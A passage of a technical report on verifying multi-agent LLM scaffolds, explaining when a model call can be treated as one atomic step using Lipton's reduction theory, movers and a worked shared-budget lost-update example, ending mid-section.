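# When a language model call can be treated as a single atomic step: Lipton reduction and linearizability

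## What it means to treat a model call as one step

An AI agent is a language model with an ordinary program around it. The model only turns text into text. The program builds the prompt, sends it, reads the reply and carries out the actions it specifies, such as editing a file or paying a bill. Engineers call this program a scaffold or a harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) explain in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that "scaffold" first meant whatever the program assembles before the model runs, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, while "harness" has come to mean the whole surrounding layer. They drop the distinction because agents keep reassembling those parts while running. Below, "scaffold" means the whole layer, which is roughly how Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use "scaffolding" in *Language-Based Agent Control* for the application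 code that the developer writes around the model.

A model call includes everything from assembling the context for one request to applying the response. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the time a model spends generating at seconds to minutes, and the time a tool needs at milliseconds. Proofs about scaffolds usually ignore the call's duration and treat it as a single step that returns some value. This does no harm when one agent works alone. But if several agents use the same files or the same account, one may change something while another's model is still generating, and the proof leaves out that source of errors. The methods for deciding when a call can safely be treated as one step come from research on concurrent programs that goes back to the 1970s.

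### Shared state and interleavings

Yang and colleagues classify state by who can change it. An agent's context window and reasoning trace are local because only the agent can change them. A file system is environment state, and so is the agent's own mailbox, because other agents write to it by sending messages. From here on, this report uses "shared state" slightly more broadly, for anything that another agent, process or person can read or change while the call runs. The definition includes reading because anyone who sees a half-finished change may act on it.

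Each running agent is a process, a series of steps in a fixed order. When several processes run at once, their steps can mix in any order that keeps each process's own steps in sequence and is allowed by locks and similar devices. Each such order is called an interleaving. *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions* (Enea, Farzan and Klumpp, 2026) represents an interleaving as a sequence of actions, each tagged with the number of the thread that performs it.

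A sequence of steps is atomic if it behaves as one step, with no step of another process in between. *LAGC Semantics of Concurrent Programming Languages* (2022) gives an example in which one process sets x to 1 and then y to x + 1, while another sets x to 2. If the first process's two assignments are atomic, the second process can run only before or after them, and y ends at 2 in both cases. Without atomicity, the second process can also run between them, and y then ends at 3.

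Database engineers use "atomic" differently, to mean that a transaction either happens completely or leaves no trace. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) applies the word to tool calls in this sense. A payment can be atomic in this sense even if somebody changed the balance it was based on a minute before it went through.

### The model as an arbitrary return value

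Nobody can prove which answer a model will give, so proofs about scaffolds tend to assume that it may return any value of the permitted form, chosen by an adversary. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle", limited only by the typed interface through which its requests must pass. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the agents responses from an oracle trace, a sequence of responses with unrestricted content, and proves theorems that hold for every such trace. Assuming arbitrary responses covers hallucination, tool errors and prompt injection (text planted by an attacker that the model obeys as an instruction).

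An adversary can always give a useless answer or, as Metere notes, decline to act at all, so we cannot prove this way that the task gets done. We can still prove mostly safety properties. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and any violation can be shown with a finite part of a run. *AgentRFC* (2026) writes safety properties as invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. *Soteria* (2026) writes its specifications as formulas over the whole record of an execution, for example that a reservation must be looked up before any call that cancels it.

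### Two agents and one budget

Take a shared budget that holds 100. Two agents may spend from it, and each runs the same four steps:

1. Read the recorded balance and keep a private copy, b.
2. Send the model a prompt containing b and receive an amount, m.
3. Compare m with b.
4. If m is at most b, pay m and write b − m as the new balance. Otherwise do nothing.

The safety property is that the agents together never pay out more than 100.

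If each agent's sequence is atomic, the property has a short proof. At the start, the recorded balance plus the total paid is 100, and the balance is not negative. If the scaffold refuses a payment, neither number changes. If it pays, m moves from the balance to the total, so the sum is still 100, and because m was at most b, the new balance is not negative. Both facts therefore hold after every run, so the total paid cannot exceed 100. This holds for any number of agents and runs, and whatever the model returns, provided the scaffold accepts only nonnegative numbers for m. Otherwise, a reply of −50 would raise the recorded balance to 150. For example, if the first agent's model returns 60, the scaffold pays and 40 remains. If the second agent's model also returns 60, the scaffold compares 60 with 40 and refuses.

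Now let the steps interleave.

| Order | Agent A | Agent B | Recorded balance | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | model returns 60 | | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | | model returns 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 is at most 100 | | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | | 60 is at most 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | pays 60, writes 40 | | 40 | 60 |
| 8 | | pays 60, writes 40 | 40 | 120 |

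The agents have paid 120 from a balance of 100, yet the recorded balance is 40. Both scaffolds ran their checks, and each model's request was within the balance it was shown. Someone monitoring only the recorded balance would miss the error, because 40 is a valid balance. *CoAgent* (2026) describes such anomalies by comparison with serial execution, in which the agents run one after the other. Two replies of 60 would then end with 60 paid and 40 recorded, whichever agent ran first, so a total of 120 paid matches no serial order.

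This is a lost update, in which two processes read the same value, each computes a new one from it, and the later write erases the earlier one. Lipton (1975), in *Reduction*, gives an example in which two processes each add 1 to a variable that starts at 0, and the variable can end at 1 instead of 2. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

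Sterling's budget example is almost identical to the lost update, except that it preserves the evidence a lost update destroys. The limit is $100,000, one agent can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. Either payment alone is within the limit, but together they exceed it. Database researchers call this write skew. The agents write to a shared log, so both payments are on record and an auditor could add them up.

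### What atomicity saves

*The One Page Model Checker* represents an interleaving of two threads as a string of 0s and 1s, where each digit shows which thread takes the next step. If each thread has four steps, the string has four 0s and four 1s, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 possible interleavings. If each thread is a single atomic step, there are only two, 01 and 10.

When both models return 60, 68 of the 70 orders overspend, paying out 120. The property holds only if one agent writes before the other reads. Because each agent reads first and writes last, one must finish before the other begins, which happens in exactly two orders. This count doesn't measure how often each order occurs, which depends on timing. Slow model calls make overlap more likely. If a call takes a minute, any two agents that start within the same minute can collide.

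The number of interleavings also grows quickly. Three agents with four steps each have 34,650 interleavings, compared with 6 if each agent is one atomic step. In the two-agent version, splitting each agent's last step into a payment and a separate write, which is closer to how real systems work, raises the number from 70 to 252. A proof by invariants avoids checking these cases one at a time, but it also gets harder as the number of steps grows. Lipton complains of assertions of the form "if process 1 is here and process 2 is there, then …", which multiply with the number of places where a process can pause. The atomic version of the budget needed one invariant, which is false in the interleaved version at row 8 of the table.

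### Lipton's question

Let P be a parallel program and R a sequence of statements inside it. It is often easy to prove that P has some property if nothing can interrupt R, and usually hard if something can. Lipton defines the reduction of P by R as the program in which R has become one indivisible action, and gives sufficient conditions under which P has certain properties exactly when its reduction does.

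Lipton's opening example of an R has three instructions: copy x into r, increment r, and copy r back into x. Replacing the increment with a model call's inference gives the basic structure of the budget agent, except that the middle instruction now takes a minute.

For a safety property, one direction of the equivalence is immediate. Every run of the reduced program is also a run of the original, so any violation in the reduced program is also a violation in the original. The other direction needs a proof, because the original has runs that the reduced program lacks. The two conventions for modelling a call have opposite effects on the set of runs. Letting the call return an arbitrary value adds runs, including some with answers that no real language model would give, so this convention is conservative. Treating the call as atomic removes runs, and those may be exactly the ones that overspend.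 A proof can therefore cover every possible answer from the language model and still be wrong about the system.

The two conventions can also be used separately. Khan models an agent operation as a read phase, a generation phase and a write phase. Only the write is atomic, and Khan explicitly does not treat generation as instantaneous. The proofs still place no constraints on the written values.

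Verification researchers still use Lipton's method. Enea and colleagues list several proof systems that include it, with applications to a concurrent garbage collector and an implementation of the Paxos protocol. No published work appears to apply it to a language model call, so any argument for that case has to rely directly on Lipton's definitions and theorems.

### Inference alone, or the whole sequence

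"The model call is atomic" can mean two things, and much depends on which.

The weaker claim covers only inference, the time between sending the prompt and receiving the reply, and is usually easy to defend. Yang and colleagues observe that a model's reasoning has no side effects on the shared environment. Other agents can't affect the reasoning either, because the prompt is fixed once the scaffold has sent it. We can therefore treat inference as happening at a single instant, as long as the request does not make the provider fetch or change anything during inference.

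The stronger claim, that the whole sequence from reading the balance to writing it back is atomic, does not follow from the weaker one. In the table above, every step, including each inference, already occupies a single row, yet the agents still pay 120. *Observationally Cooperative Multithreading* (2015) likewise warns programmers that a sequence of atomic operations in ordinary code is not automatically atomic.

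Formal models of agents differ in which claim they assume. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) has a single evaluation rule that samples a reply and appends it to the current conversation. This is the weaker claim, since the rule covers only inference and the agent's own conversation. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) also treats the model's reply as a single step, and splits one turn of the agent loop into seven phases, with the model's thinking first and the tool call fourth. Its construct for running two agents in parallel pairs their results and does not address the order of their steps. Its theorems concern types and termination and do not cover the budget problem.

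Sterling goes further. One rule of that calculus picks an agent, reads the current state, gives the agent its part of that state and gets the agent's proposal, all in a single step. The calculus has no concurrent composition, but Sterling argues that the theorems still cover all concurrent schedules because the oracle trace also decides whose turn comes next. This argument covers schedules made of whole turns, but not the case where one agent's spending goes through while another agent's model is still working from the old balance. The spending limit would probably still hold in that case, because a separate component checks that the state resulting from each proposal would stay within the limit before committing it. The budget agents above have no such component and compare the amount with a private copy of the balance that may be a minute old.

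How often the state changes during that minute depends on the work. In three workloads run with real models, Khan found operations committing on outdated reads at rates of 1%, 35% and 100%. The workloads with the lowest and highest rates were engineered to produce those extremes.

To test whether the stronger claim holds for a particular scaffold, we first list everything the call reads and changes while it runs. For each step, we then check whether it could swap places with the neighbouring steps of other processes without changing the result, which is the subject of Lipton's theory of movers. We also check that a call that has taken effect can always finish, and look for the instant at which it appears to take effect, which is the subject of linearizability. A call that fails any of these checks needs repair before anyone relies on the proof. Even if it passes, we still have to check which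 of the proven properties carry over to the real system.

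## Listing what a model call reads and changes while it runs

For each access to shared state, the list records which state is involved, whether the call reads or changes it, and what else can access it while the call runs. A missing entry is worse than an unnecessary one, because nobody will check a step that isn't on the list. The simplest way to build the list is to follow the call in order as the scaffold assembles the context, sends the request, waits for inference, receives the response, parses it and acts on it.

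### Assembling the context

The context usually combines a system prompt, the conversation so far and material for the task, such as files, database rows or messages from other agents. The scaffold reads these one at a time. Suppose it reads one file, another agent edits that file and then a second one, and the scaffold then reads the second. The context now holds the old version of the first file and the new version of the second, a combination that never existed on disk. The list therefore needs a separate entry for each read.

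Many agents also keep notes in a memory store, a database that outlasts the session. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), an article about a server that coordinates agents, points out that memory systems such as Letta, Zep and Mem0 assume a single writer for each item and offer no transactions across agents. If two agents share such a store, either can overwrite a note while the other's call is running.

The set of available tools can change too. Scaffolds often get tools from remote servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for them, and whoever runs a server can add or remove tools at any time. In Khan's read–generate–write model of an agent operation, the read phase therefore records which tools exist, and the write phase records them again. If a tool disappears in between, the agent has planned around a tool that no longer exists. Khan calls this a phantom tool, and it has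 no counterpart in classical database theory.

### Sending the request

Some requests contain everything the model will see. Anthropic describes its Messages API, which programs use to call its models, as supporting "stateless" conversations. The scaffold stores the conversation history and resends it with each call, so the history stays private to the scaffold.

OpenAI's customers can do the same, or they can store the conversation on OpenAI's servers and send only an identifier. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the server then puts the stored items in front of the new input, and adds the new input and the output to the conversation after the response completes. The call reads the conversation before inference and changes it afterwards, as the budget agent does with the balance. Other processes may be using the same conversation, because OpenAI lets developers share one across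 sessions, devices and jobs.

A lock on OpenAI's servers prevents lost updates to a conversation. In *Parallel Response calls to the same Conversation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who sent two requests at once got an error because another process was already operating on the conversation. A reply explains that a conversation accepts only one active request at a time. A scaffold's own requests can also conflict with each other. The developer in *How to pass function call outputs while streaming using Responses API?* got the error by returning a tool's output before the previous response had finished streaming. In *Conversation_locked error in Responses API*, the error appeared only on some of the follow-up requests that delivered tool outputs.

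The lock seems to cover only a single request, so another job could presumably add items to the conversation between requests, while the scaffold is running a tool. Microsoft's *create conversation items*, which documents a similar interface on Azure, includes items that add tools and items that change the configuration of all later responses until another update replaces it. Any process that can write to the conversation may therefore be able to change the settings of another agent's next call.

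Developers can avoid sharing a conversation by naming an earlier response to continue from. Several requests can continue from the same response, and each creates its own branch. A request to OpenAI can also refer to a stored prompt template, with an optional version number. If the scaffold leaves the version out, anyone who can edit the template can probably change the prompt.

### Quotas and spending limits

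OpenAI limits the number of requests and tokens (the word fragments that models process) per minute. The limits apply to whole organizations and projects, not to individual users, and some models share a limit. One agent can therefore use up another's allowance even if the two share no files or data. Failed requests also count, so constant retrying makes the shortage worse. Organizations can also limit their spending, but OpenAI warns that changes to these limits can take time to apply, so a lowered limit may not affect the next call.

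A quota affects whether an answer arrives but not its content. A proof of a safety property already covers refused requests if it allows an error as a return value.

The exception is a scaffold that makes decisions based on the quota. OpenAI can report the remaining requests and tokens in response headers, and a scaffold might read them before starting more work. Two scaffolds could both read that 60,000 tokens are left and start jobs that need 50,000 each. This has the same structure as the budget example, except that OpenAI enforces the limit, so the scaffolds can't exceed it. At least one will have to stop or wait partway through its job.

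### Tools that run during inference

The provider may run tools on its own servers before it returns the response. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a loop in which the model requests a tool, such as web search, the API runs it, and the model continues with the results. The response includes the searches and their results, but the scaffold doesn't run them.

When a model searches the web during a call, each search reads pages at a time the scaffold doesn't choose, and the pages' owners can change them. Inference then includes several reads at different times, so we can't treat it as happening at a single instant. The call may also change outside data. OpenAI's API can connect the model to Google Drive, SharePoint and third-party MCP servers, and an MCP server may offer tools that modify data.

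The provider can also split one turn across several requests. When Anthropic's loop runs for a long time, the API may pause it and return an unfinished response, which the scaffold sends back in a second model call to continue the turn. The first response may end with a tool request that the API runs only at the start of the second call.

The API also postpones running its own tool if the model requests it together with one that the scaffold must run. Suppose the model requests a web page and a shell command together. The API returns without fetching the page, and the scaffold runs the command. The API then fetches the page at the start of the next model call, so the fetch belongs on that call's list. If the command publishes a new version of the page, the model will receive the new version, even though it requested the page before the command ran.

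A model call that uses Anthropic's code execution tool can also read and change files. The tool runs in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and the files are available in the next request only if the scaffold sends the container's identifier again. The files are private unless two agents use the same container.

### Other requests in the same batch

Even when a call uses no tools, other people's requests can affect its output. Providers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the result because of rounding. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Inference involves sums with many terms, and the software may group the terms differently for different batch sizes. The model's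 scores for the next token then differ slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the system picks, and all the following text depends on that choice.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab argued that identical language model calls can return different outputs mainly because the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, varies unpredictably (quoted in Willison 2025). This applies to servers with ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. A common explanation had been that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argued that this isn't the main cause, because a typical pass through a model contains no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. The lab also released code for inference that doesn't depend on batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a vendor of code-editing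 models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs with ordinary inference, and only one with the batch-invariant version. It puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

None of this affects proofs that allow arbitrary return values, but it does affect proofs that assume determinism. Khan treats the output as a fixed function of the values the agent read and the tools it saw, and acknowledges that much depends on this assumption. Without it, Khan's method can still detect that an agent read an outdated value, but can't establish whether the agent would have acted differently with the current one. Some production systems avoid the problem by recording each reply and reusing it when they replay a run. Assumptions about probability may also fail, because agents that share a server add to each other's load, so their errors may not be independent.

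### Receiving the response

The provider either sends the response whole or streams it in pieces as the model generates it. In Anthropic's format, a tool request starts with one event, and its arguments follow in fragments. The result of a provider-run tool arrives in a single event.

Streaming adds nothing to the list if the scaffold collects the pieces privately and waits for the end. If it displays the text or acts on part of it, the call changes shared state before inference ends, and each such change belongs on the list. An error can also interrupt the stream, and OpenAI advises against automatically resending a request after using some of its output.

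A model call can also leave a copy of its response that others can read. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days and shows them in its dashboard unless the developer turns storage off. This copy belongs on the list, but it matters only if a person or program acts on it.

### Parsing and acting

Parsing usually involves only the reply and the scaffold's own code. It reads shared state if the scaffold checks the reply against something others can edit, such as a file of permitted commands.

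Actions are harder to list, because a tool call can affect more than its arguments indicate. *CoAgent* gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that manages programs on a cluster of machines. A command that applies a new configuration also triggers a background process that keeps adjusting the cluster to match that configuration. The list should include what that process changes.

Some changes also contain a read. Adding a line to a file builds on the existing contents, so it is a read-modify-write. Setting a field to 40 doesn't depend on what the field held before, so *CoAgent* calls it a blind write. *CoAgent* distinguishes the two by whether doing the action twice would cause harm. Adding a line twice leaves two lines, but setting a field to 40 twice is harmless.

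If a proof allows the model to return any permitted value, the list must cover every action the tools permit. For example, the list for an agent with a delete tool must include deletion, even if the agent has never deleted anything.

### Facts remembered from earlier turns

An agent's context includes values it read during earlier calls. *CoAgent* points out that these do not update themselves. If another agent changes a value after the first agent reads it, the first agent keeps relying on the old value until it rereads the value or receives a message about the change.

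In S-Bus, agents fetch named pieces of shared text, and the server logs each fetch with a version number. Khan measured how often agents referred to shared text without a matching fetch in the log. Teams of four GPT-4o-mini agents worked on 21 tasks derived from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, with five 20-step runs per task. The agents referred to shared text 128,622 times, and 73.9% of those references had no matching fetch. The share ranged from 51.1% to 83.6% across task types.

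*CoAgent* cites this result as 74% of reads being invisible to S-Bus. According to Khan, the agents were remembering text they had fetched earlier, rather than getting it by some other route, such as a shell. An agent might fetch a text at step 5 and use it again at step 12 without another fetch. When Khan counted everything an agent had fetched during the session, the log covered 99.8% of the texts that agents reported using.

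Both figures are rough. Khan found the references by searching the agents' output for the exact names of the texts, which misses paraphrases and counts texts that an agent mentioned but didn't use. The 99.8% figure relies on the agents' own reports. In a related experiment, a human annotator disagreed with 49% of such reports.

The list should therefore include when the agent originally read each remembered value, which may have been several calls earlier. Khan estimates that the oldest values in these experiments were about 81 seconds out of date.

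Remembered values can cause errors even when every call is atomic. Suppose an agent reads a balance of 100 in one call and, in its next call, approves a payment of 60 by comparing it with the remembered 100. If another agent spends 60 between the two calls, the payments total 120. A proof that accounts for this error has to treat the context as a private variable that persists from one call to the next, rather than assume that each call starts from the current state.

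### Why a shell makes the list hard to complete

A shell runs whatever command the model writes, and the command's text may reveal little about what it does. A command that runs a project's tests may read the whole source folder, the installed libraries and system settings. It may also write temporary files, contact a database, or start a server on a network port that another agent's tests need. *CoAgent* notes that a general program doesn't separate into reads and writes as a database query does, and that the bash shell keeps no record of either.

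*Planarian* (2026), an article on managing the state of agents, divides an agent's environment into files, running processes and external network services. A shell can reach all three, and the model may return any command, so a complete list has to include everything the shell's user account has permission to read or change.

Developers can shorten this list by running each agent in its own container. Files and processes inside the container are then private to that agent, so the list only needs to include the network and any folders shared outside the container.

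Where isolation isn't possible, a broad entry is safer than a precise guess, because an entry that is too broad makes agents wait unnecessarily, but one that is too narrow or missing lets through outdated reads and conflicting changes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system for grouping tool calls into transactions, registers everything a tool might touch if the exact resource isn't known in advance, then narrows the entry after the tool returns.

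*CoAgent* takes the shell away from its working agents. When they need a new command, they ask a separate agent, which works out what the command reads and writes and turns it into a more limited tool. Over 71 tasks on a Kubernetes cluster, this agent built 25 tools, half of them during the first 13 tasks. The working agents completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used bash, so the restriction didn't hurt performance in this test. But a language model writes the lists of reads and writes, and a proof that relies on them is valid only if they are correct.

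### Lists for the budget agent and a coding agent

The first list is for the budget agent, assuming that it uses no provider-run tools and no stored conversation.

| Stage | What the call touches | Read or change | Who else can touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the context | Recorded balance, copied to b | Read | The other agent and anyone who can edit the accounts |
| Sending the request | Token quota and spending limit | Both | Everyone in the organization who uses the API |
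| Inference | Nothing, though the batch may affect m | Neither | Other customers, through their requests |
| Receiving the response | Saved copy, if storage is on | Change | People who can read the logs |
| Parsing | Private copies m and b | Neither | Nobody |
| Acting: pay m | Accounts at the payment service | Read-modify-write | The other agent, the payee and the payment service |
| Acting: write b − m | Recorded balance | Blind write | The other agent and anyone who can edit the accounts |

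The recorded balance appears only in the first and last rows, and all of inference happens between them. Comparing m with b doesn't add another read of the balance because b is a private copy. To prove that the agents never pay out more than 100, we can ignore the batch and the saved copy. We can also ignore the quota, provided the scaffold pays nothing when the API rejects a request.

The second list is for a coding agent that shares a project folder with other agents and a human developer. The agent can use a shell and the provider's web search, and the provider's servers store its conversation.

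| Stage | What the call touches | Read or change | Who else can touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the context | Source files and written instructions | Read | Other agents, the developer and automatic formatters |
| Assembling the context | Notes in the memory store | Read | Any agent that uses the same store |
| Assembling the context | Tool list from an MCP server | Read | Whoever runs the server |
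| Assembling the context | File contents remembered from earlier calls | Read earlier | Anyone who has edited the files since |
| Sending the request | Stored conversation | Read | Any job that has access to it |
| Sending the request | Token quota and spending limit | Both | Everyone in the organization who uses the API |
| Inference | Web pages | Read | The owners of the sites |
| Receiving the response | Stored conversation | Change | Any job that has access to it |
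| Parsing | File of permitted commands | Read | Anyone who can edit the file |
| Acting: edit a file | The file's current contents | Read-modify-write | Other agents and the developer |
| Acting: run the tests | Source files, libraries, temporary files, processes, ports, databases | Both | Other agents, the developer and other programs on the machine |
| Acting: publish the changes | Shared code repository | Read-modify-write | Everyone who contributes to the project |
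| Acting: any other command | Everything the user account can access | Both | Anyone with access to the same things |

The table lists things a call might do, and a single call need not do all of them. If the agent had its own copy of the project in a container, most of the files and processes in the table would be private to it. The repository, the web pages, the stored conversation and the quota would still be shared.

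## Classifying each step by whether it can be reordered

A model call behaves as one step if we can rearrange any run so that nothing else happens during the call and the result stays the same. Suppose another agent saves a file while the call is running. If everything the call did before the save could have happened after it with the same result, the run is equivalent to one in which the save came first and nothing interrupted the call. So for each step on the list, we check whether it could move earlier or later without changing the result.

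### Four kinds of step

Lipton defines this kind of movement for computations, which are sequences of steps that a program can carry out. A step that has to wait doesn't appear in a computation until it can proceed. For example, if one agent holds a lock, the next step in a computation can't be another agent taking that lock.

Let α be any computation, and let f and h be steps of different processes. Then f is a right mover if, whenever α followed by f and then h is a computation,

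- α followed by h and then f is also a computation, and
- every variable has the same value at the end of both.

A step g is a left mover if, whenever α followed by h and then g is a computation, α followed by g and then h is also a computation and ends with the same values. Each definition covers every computation α and every such step h, so a single conflicting step in another process can stop f from being a mover.

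In *Mover Logic*, Flanagan and Freund (2024) call a step a both-mover if it can move in both directions and a non-mover if it can move in neither.

Lipton's main examples are taking and releasing a resource. Suppose agent A takes a lock and agent B then does something. B can't have taken or released that lock, because A holds it, so B's step could have come before A took the lock. Taking a lock is therefore a right mover. It isn't a left mover, because the step before it may be B releasing the same lock, which has to happen before A can take it. Releasing a lock is a left mover for the same reason that taking one is a right mover, and it isn't a right mover because the next step may be B taking the lock.

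Lipton proves this for semaphores, a general form of lock, provided the program only takes and releases them. Agents can easily break that condition. For example, a scaffold might lock a folder by creating a lock file in it while another agent lists the folder's contents. Whether the listing includes the lock file depends on which step came first, so taking the lock is no longer a mover.

The table classifies the steps that are most common in scaffolds.

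| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with private data | Both-mover | No other process can see or change the data |
| Taking a lock | Right mover | Another process's next step can't involve the lock |
| Releasing a lock | Left mover | Another process's previous step can't have involved the lock |
| Reading or writing data that everyone accesses only while holding the same lock | Both-mover | Nobody else can access the data at that time |
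| Reading data that others may write at any time | Non-mover | The value read depends on the order |
| Writing data that others may read or write at any time | Non-mover | What others read, or which write survives, depends on the order |
| Reading data that nobody will change again | Both-mover | The value is the same either way |
| Receiving a message | Right mover | The message can wait, but it can't arrive before someone sends it |
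| Sending a message | Left mover | The message can go out earlier, but not after someone receives it |

A lock protects a file only if everyone who accesses the file takes the lock. If a human developer edits the file without it, the agents' accesses to that file are non-movers, even if the agents always take the lock. Flanagan and Freund also describe a mixed case, in which writers must hold a lock but readers need not. Writes are then non-movers, because someone may be reading without the lock at the same time. Reads made while holding the lock are both-movers, and reads made without it are non-movers.

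Some steps commute even though they change the same data. *Dynamic Reductions for Model Checking Concurrent Software* (Günther, Laarman and colleagues, 2016) mentions two processes that each add to a counter in one atomic operation. The total is the same in either order, so the two additions can be swapped, but an addition can't be swapped with a read of the counter. Two agents' additions of lines to a shared file can't be swapped either, because the order of the lines shows which agent wrote first.

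### Lipton's theorem

Suppose one process runs a sequence of steps S₁, …, Sₖ in which every step before some step Sᵢ is a right mover and every step after it is a left mover. Sᵢ itself can be any kind of step. Suppose also that each step after the first can always execute, which must be checked separately. Lipton proves that the program then has the same final states whether or not other processes can interrupt the sequence. A final state is one from which no process can take another step, because each has finished or is stuck.

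Flanagan and Freund write the condition as the pattern R\*[N]L\*, meaning any number of right movers, then at most one non-mover, then any number of left movers. Both-movers fit anywhere in the pattern. The step that doesn't need to move is the commit step, where the whole sequence takes effect.

The proof consists of swapping neighbouring steps. In *Reduction in TLA* (1998), Cohen and Lamport illustrate it with a run of seven steps. One process performs r, x, l₁ and l₂, where r is a right mover, l₁ and l₂ are left movers, and x may be a non-mover. Other processes perform e₁, e₂ and e₃ in between.

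| Swap | Order of steps afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original run | r, e₁, x, e₂, e₃, l₁, l₂ |
| r moves right past e₁ | e₁, r, x, e₂, e₃, l₁, l₂ |
| l₁ moves left past e₃ | e₁, r, x, e₂, l₁, e₃, l₂ |
| l₁ moves left past e₂ | e₁, r, x, l₁, e₂, e₃, l₂ |
| l₂ moves left past e₃ | e₁, r, x, l₁, e₂, l₂, e₃ |
| l₂ moves left past e₂ | e₁, r, x, l₁, l₂, e₂, e₃ |

No swap changes the final values, by the definition of a mover, so the last row ends in the same state as the first. The process's four steps are consecutive in the last row, so that row is also a run of the program in which the four steps form a single atomic step. The other processes' steps keep their original order. If the sequence occurs more than once in a run, we gather its steps one occurrence at a time.

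Cohen and Lamport describe the part before x as the phase in which the process receives information from its environment, and the part after x as the phase in which it sends information out. Two-phase locking, a standard database method, follows this pattern. A transaction takes all its locks before it releases any, so it behaves as one step.

### What goes wrong when steps can't move

Lipton gives a small program that shows why the steps have to be movers. Two variables, x and y, start at 0. One process sets x to 0 once and stops. The other repeats three steps:

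1. Set x to 1.
2. Copy x to y.
3. Wait until y is greater than 0, then subtract 1 from it.

If steps 1 and 2 are atomic, y is always 1 when the process reaches step 3, so the process runs forever. In the real program they aren't atomic, so the other process can set x to 0 between them. If that happens, step 2 copies 0 to y and the process waits at step 3 forever.

The first two steps never block, but neither can move past "set x to 0" without changing the result. If "set x to 1" moved right past it, x would end at 1 instead of 0. If "copy x to y" moved left past it, y would end at 1 instead of 0. An agent has the same problem if it writes a file and then rereads it to report its contents, while another agent may overwrite the file in between.

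We also have to check each step against later steps in other processes, not only the steps next to it. In an example from Günther and colleagues, one process sets x to 0 and then y to 2, while another sets y to 1 and then copies y to x. Their first steps can trade places, because one involves only x and the other only y. If we made both sequences atomic on that basis, the program would end with x = 1 and y = 1, or with x = 0 and y = 2. But the real program can also set x to 0, set y to 1, copy 1 to x and finally set y to 2, which leaves x = 1 and y = 2. The atomic version can't produce that result, because "set x to 0" can't trade places with the later copy to x.

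To justify treating a call as atomic, a scaffold has to account for every step that another process might take while the call runs. Checking at the start of the call that nobody else is editing the same file isn't enough.

### Sequences with one shared access

The simplest reducible sequences access shared state only once. Their other steps use private data and are both-movers, so the shared access can be the commit step whatever its class. A sequence with only one access to shared state is therefore atomic. Cohen and Lamport show that this rule follows from their own theorem, and cite a 1976 article by Owicki and Gries for it.

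An agent passes this test if it reads one shared document, has the model summarize it, and keeps the summary in its own context. An agent also passes if it writes one shared file using only instructions it already had. But the access itself has to be atomic. If the scaffold reads a long document in several operations and someone can edit the document between them, each operation counts as a separate access.

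If an agent reads two shared files that others can edit, each read is a non-mover, so the sequence doesn't fit the pattern. This is why an agent's context can contain a combination of file versions that never existed on disk at the same time. If nobody else can change either file, both reads are both-movers and the sequence fits.

Isolation works for the same reason. If a coding agent has its own copy of a project in a container, reading files, editing them and running tests are all both-movers, as long as none of these steps uses the network or a shared folder. A call that does this and then publishes its changes in one atomic operation has a single non-mover. The reduction fails if the call first downloads the latest version from the shared repository, because the download is a second access to shared state.

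### Receiving before sending

When agents share only messages, an agent's turn fits the pattern if it receives all its messages before sending any, because receives are right movers and sends are left movers. Verification researchers use this rule for distributed systems. They prove the protocol correct as if each machine handled its input in one step, then check that the code never receives a message after sending one within the same step.

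The rule depends on how the network delivers messages. Sends are left movers if the network can delay messages and deliver them in any order, because a message sent earlier can still arrive at the same time. If messages go straight into an inbox that keeps them in order of arrival, two agents' sends to that inbox can't be swapped, because the recipient would see the messages in a different order and a language model may then respond differently. Giving each sender a separate inbox avoids this, provided the recipient doesn't learn the order of messages across inboxes.

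Reading the clock also limits how freely a step can be reordered, even if the processes exchange no messages, because the reading shows when the step happened. The rule allows one clock reading per turn, after all the receives and before all the sends. Waiting for a message counts as a clock reading, and so does checking for one and finding none. A scaffold that puts the current time in the prompt should therefore read the clock after collecting the agent's messages, and shouldn't read it again to timestamp the reply.

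If an agent's scaffold collects the waiting messages, calls the model and then sends the replies, the turn fits the pattern of receive, infer, send. But the scaffold also sends a request to the model provider and then receives a response, which is the wrong order. This doesn't matter if other agents can't observe the request or influence the response, because the provider then acts as part of the agent's private computation. It can matter if the provider stores the conversation and another job can add to it.

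If a tool runs on a server that other agents use, calling it is a send and getting the result is a receive. A turn that calls such a tool, waits for the result and then sends a message has a receive after a send, so it doesn't fit the pattern of receives followed by sends. We can often split the turn into parts that do fit by treating the arrival of the result as the start of the next model call. Each model call may then be atomic, but the whole turn is not, and a proof has to allow other agents to act between the two calls.

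### When inference can move

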